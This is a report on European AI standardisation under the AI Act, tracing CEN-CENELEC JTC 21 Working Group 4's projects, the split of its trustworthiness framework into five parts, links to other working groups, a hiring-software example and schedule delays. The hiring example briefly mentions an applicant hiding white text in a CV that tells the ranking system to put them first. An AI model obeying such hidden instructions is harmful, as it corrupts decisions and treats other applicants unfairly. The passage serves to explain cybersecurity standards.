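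The task group circulates information about what the committees are doing and tries to bring in more civil society organisations. It does not draft standards. Placing it in Working Group 1 makes sense because a consumer organisation may care as much about data quality, which Working Group 3 handles, as about anything in Working Group 4. But CEN only allows members of the parent working group to join a subgroup, so an organisation that wants to join the task group must first get an expert into Working Group 1.

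Lack of money and skills is a further obstacle. At the November 2023 webinar, Adam Leon Smith, a delegate to both the international and the European committees, said civil society was represented "a bit" but poorly funded. Hallensleben wanted people who could write and build consensus, and warned that passion for an issue and a talent for lobbying were not enough. That is a fair requirement for a drafting group, but large companies can meet it more easily than charities.

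Organisations without such people can still try to influence their country's vote. For example, the Task Group Inclusiveness urged civil society groups to contact their national standards bodies before voting on the proposal for the trustworthiness framework closed on 23 January 2024. The framework later became Working Group 4's main project.

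## What Working Group 4 was given and where its work meets the other groups, 2022 to 2026

Working Group 4's early projects on nudging, sustainability and AI ethicists went in different directions.

The nudging project moved to the international level, where SC 42 is developing ISO/IEC 25029. According to the Task Group Inclusiveness, SC 42 was still working through comments on the draft in February 2026. The draft contains requirements for designing nudges responsibly, along with definitions and guidelines. It could cover a shopping app that learns which customers give in to a countdown clock and shows the clock only to them. An earlier StandICT.eu list of convenor Enrico Panai's work includes a European nudging project, JT021003, but the latest list does not.

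The sustainability project led to a technical report in 2025. The report's description at iTeh Standards divides emissions into four "scopes". Scope 1 covers fuel that an organisation burns directly, Scope 2 covers the electricity it uses, and Scope 3 covers the rest of a technology's life cycle. Scope 4 covers emissions that AI helps to avoid, for example by shifting electricity demand to times when supply is plentiful. Scope 4 is the easiest to dispute because it depends on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the AI system.

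The project on ethicists became EN 18274, which sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes an ethicist needs. Employers can use it when hiring. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed the standard as published in July 2026, and it seems to be the first full European standard that the group drafted itself.

### What the Commission's request changed

The standardisation request of May 2023 made Working Group 4 much more important. Five of the request's ten subjects went to Working Group 4, three to Working Group 2 and one each to Working Groups 3 and 5.

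| Subject | AI Act article | Main document | Group | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | WG 2 | Public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | WG 3 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Record keeping | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | WG 4 | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | WG 4 | Under development in July 2026 |
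| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | WG 4 | German public enquiry until 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-4 | WG 4 | Under development |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-5 | WG 4 | Under development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | WG 5 | National draft dated July 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | WG 2 | Citation in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | WG 2 | Under development in July 2026 |

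Bias stayed in Working Group 3, where the Task Group Inclusiveness placed it alongside datasets in December 2025 and again in February 2026. The two subjects overlap. The dataset standard will include ways to measure how well data represent the people or things they describe, and the bias standard covers bias from data as well as from the design of an algorithm. The bias standard deals only with bias that the provider or deployer did not intend.

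The Commission wrote its 2023 request while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, and replaced it in June 2025, after the Act was final. By then Working Group 4 had begun to divide its main project.

### From one framework to five standards

The trustworthiness framework started as a single work item, JT021008. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a start date of 9 April 2024 and a very broad scope, covering terminology, concepts, "high-level horizontal requirements", guidance, and a method for adapting these to particular stakeholders, sectors or applications. ISS, the Serbian standards body, records that a comment period closed in November 2024.

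In May 2025, a month after the first request's deadline, accuracy and robustness became a separate Part 2 with its own work item, JT021047, according to DIN. Logging, transparency and human oversight stayed together in Part 1. On 11 March 2026 ISS (2026) opened a project for a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By July those two subjects had separate parts as well, and Panai's latest list on StandICT.eu also separates accuracy from robustness. The five parts are:

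- Part 1, logging: the events that a system must record automatically
- Part 2, transparency: the information that a provider gives to the organisation using the system
- Part 3, human oversight: the means by which people can monitor the system and overrule it
- Part 4, accuracy: how well the system does its task
- Part 5, robustness: how well it copes with errors, faults and unexpected conditions

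The numbers can cause confusion. In February 2026 "prEN 18229-2" meant accuracy and robustness, and it now means transparency.

Panai argues that the split helps small companies. The Commission can cite each part separately, so a company with a narrow product could show conformity with the one or two parts that concern it rather than a single large standard. But Articles 12 to 15 apply to every high-risk system, so a company that relies on the standards will normally need all five parts. The split does help a company that wants to follow the standard on logging, for example, and show in its own way that it meets the other requirements.

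Speed is probably a better reason for the splitting, since a dispute about robustness does not delay work on logging when the two are in separate parts. The Commission may also have had a role, because the last round of splitting came soon after the group sent it the old Part 1 for assessment. No public document supports either explanation.

Splitting the framework also creates extra work, because the parts need consistent definitions. Definitions take up about five of the roughly twenty pages in the draft on logging. If the other parts repeat them, the group may have to make the same correction five times.

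### Projects outside the request

The group also has several projects that do not answer the request directly. It is preparing a technical report on assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights, and two technical specifications, one on tools for handling ethical issues and one on training organisations in ethics and social concerns. A planned European standard, prEN 18287, would follow up the 2025 report on sustainability. Earlier lists described the project as "guidelines and metrics", but its July 2026 title refers to "requirements and guidance" for evaluating environmental impact.

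The document with "fundamental rights" in its title will be a technical report, so it will be among the weakest legally. Working Group 2's risk management standard also covers fundamental rights, and it could bring a presumption of conformity. Working Group 4, in turn, has a project on managing risk in critical digital infrastructure, which StandICT.eu describes as a complement to Working Group 2's standard.

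### How the groups' standards fit together

A company cannot apply Working Group 4's logging standard without also using three other documents. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 draft of Part 1, lists them as "normative references", meaning that their content forms part of its requirements. Two are Working Group 2's standards on risk management and quality management. The third is the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) assigns to Working Group 3 on the European side.

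Working Group 2 mainly covers what the provider has to do as an organisation. iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2* describes a draft risk management standard under which a provider identifies hazards, evaluates and controls the risks, and checks whether the controls work. The draft does not specify how much risk is acceptable, but it requires the provider to set objective criteria for deciding this. The quality management standard covers the provider's procedures more generally, and the conformity assessment standard will cover how to show that a system meets the Act.

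A provider needs to know the hazards before it can decide what to log, because Part 1 includes events that help people analyse hazardous situations.

Working Group 3 supplies more of the technical methods. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a deliberate division of labour on logging. The international standard provides the technical foundation, including common capabilities and an information model. The European standard fits this foundation to the AI Act and includes the annex linking its clauses to the law. Work on accuracy may be divided similarly, since Working Group 3 is developing methods for evaluating computer vision and language systems while Working Group 4 writes the general requirements.

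Working Groups 4 and 5 split the work on Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness is roughly about accidents and cybersecurity about attacks, but the same weakness can matter for both. A system that misreads a smudged document may also misread one that somebody has altered on purpose. Working Group 5 had to redraft its text extensively in late 2025, after the Commission found that the text did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

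JTC 21 anticipated problems of this kind. In December 2025, Working Group 1 reported on a technical coherence forum. The forum's members look for gaps and inconsistent terms across the projects, and use specific examples to work out how provisions in different projects connect.

The 2022 framework listed transparency under engineering, but DIN's *Information technology* (2024), an entry for the transparency taxonomy JT021022, lists Working Group 4 as the responsible European group. It gives the project's start date as 22 September 2023, more than six months before that of the trustworthiness framework. The international partner was SC 42's trustworthiness group.

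JTC 21 most likely gave the taxonomy to the group closest to its international partner and later gave the transparency requirements to the same experts. This is an inference from the dates and assignments, but it would make sense for one group to handle both documents.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants by their CVs, which the Act would normally treat as high-risk. Early in the design, the company would use Working Group 2's risk management standard to identify possible harms, such as low rankings for people who took time off to raise children. Working Group 3's dataset standard would help the company check whether the CVs used for training represent the people who will apply. The bias standard would cover how to find and treat unwanted differences in the rankings, such as those between men and women.

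Working Group 4's standards would cover much of what the employer experiences. The company would have to explain what the system can and cannot judge (transparency), give recruiters a workable way to overrule a ranking (human oversight), assess how well the system ranks people (accuracy) and consider what happens when a CV has an unusual layout (robustness). Working Group 5's cybersecurity standard would cover cases where an applicant hides white text in a CV telling the system to rank them first. For the system's logs, the company would need both Working Group 4's Part 1 and the international standard that Working Group 3 handles.

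Working Group 2's conformity assessment standard would help with the checks that the Act requires before the system is sold. Once the system is on the market, the company would manage updates and monitor problems under the group's quality management standard.

A single complaint could involve several of these standards. If the system marks down a woman for a career break, the company may have failed to list this as a risk (covered by Working Group 2), or the training data may have included too few people like her (Working Group 3). The recruiter may also have had no time to question the ranking (Working Group 4).

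### Can one standard serve every sector?

The same standards would apply to software that ranks applicants and to software that grades exams. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, Mélanie Gornet (2025) argues that this breadth makes it harder to write clear and precise requirements. The thesis includes interviews with JTC 21 experts.

Gornet argues that even technical definitions can involve choices about values, and that standards bodies avoid the hardest of these choices by keeping their requirements general. The resulting standards repeat the principles in ethics charters without making them specific enough to follow. She sees this risk in the trustworthiness framework in particular, and proposes standards for specific uses instead. A standard for all sectors might require that the person overseeing a system have enough time to intervene,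 while one for hiring could specify how many rejected applications a recruiter should reread.

The reply is that experts can write common requirements and have providers adapt them to each case. The framework's original scope supports this, because the framework was meant to include a method for doing so. But the scope of the May 2026 draft on logging no longer mentions such a method and describes the document only as not specific to any sector. Much of the adaptation now seems to happen through risk management, since different systems have different hazards and so need to record different events.

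The logging draft also has a section on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Its specific headings are the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review the results. These closely follow a list in Article 12 of the Act, which seems to support Gornet's view that standards repeat the law. But the section is two to three pages long, much longer than the list, so it probably adds some detail.

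Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, before the group divided the framework, so her warning was a forecast about the current drafts. It seems too pessimistic about logging, where experts can say fairly precisely what to record once they know the hazards. It is more convincing on human oversight and rights generally. Adapting a requirement to its context means somebody has to decide what is adequate, and under Working Group 2's draft the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk. The Focus Group had wanted to leave that judgement to the law.

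Standards for specific uses would not help much either where nobody knows how to measure a property well. The European Files attributes the difficulty of defining trustworthiness requirements to a lack of maturity or scientific consensus.

Gornet found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, so better expertise on rights might help. In 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) signed a memorandum of understanding with CEN and CENELEC to contribute its research and expertise to JTC 21. The agency has studied high-risk AI by interviewing providers and users in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. General standards tend to lack this kind of detail. The agreement covers the whole committee, and FRA's announcement mentions no right to vote on drafts or block them.

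### Delays and the AI Act timetable

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, then adopted a new request in June 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2026, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The later date is more plausible, because August 2025 was only two months after the new request was adopted and the Council document contains slides from the committee's own secretariat. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates.

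Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In its slides, the secretariat mentioned the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts new to drafting standards. These explanations are compatible, since a large committee can still lack people who can write a good standard.

The EU responded by postponing the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

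The trustworthiness framework has fallen further behind schedule. In late 2025 JTC 21 expected the enquiry on the old Part 1 to begin on 23 January 2026, but according to ISS (2026) an enquiry covering only logging began on 28 May. The German enquiry on human oversight ended on 7 October, according to DIN. On 28 October CEN-CENELEC published a report on the committee's October meeting in Winterthur, headlined "Final stretch before the publication of harmonized standards".

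The draft quality management standard received 1,288 comments and failed its first vote, both on the number of countries in favour and on their share of the population. The Commission still cited the finished standard about nine months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, it could cite the logging standard around May 2027 and the human oversight standard around July.

Standards for accuracy and robustness are less certain to arrive in time. The draft covering both looked almost ready for enquiry in February 2026, but neither subject appears in Portail Qualité's July list of the committee's major projects. If their enquiries opened in January 2027 and work continued at the same pace, the standards would be cited around the end of that year, just after the rules begin to apply to hiring software. Until then, companies would have to demonstrate accuracy and robustness without a harmonised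 standard, though they could use common specifications if the Commission had adopted them.
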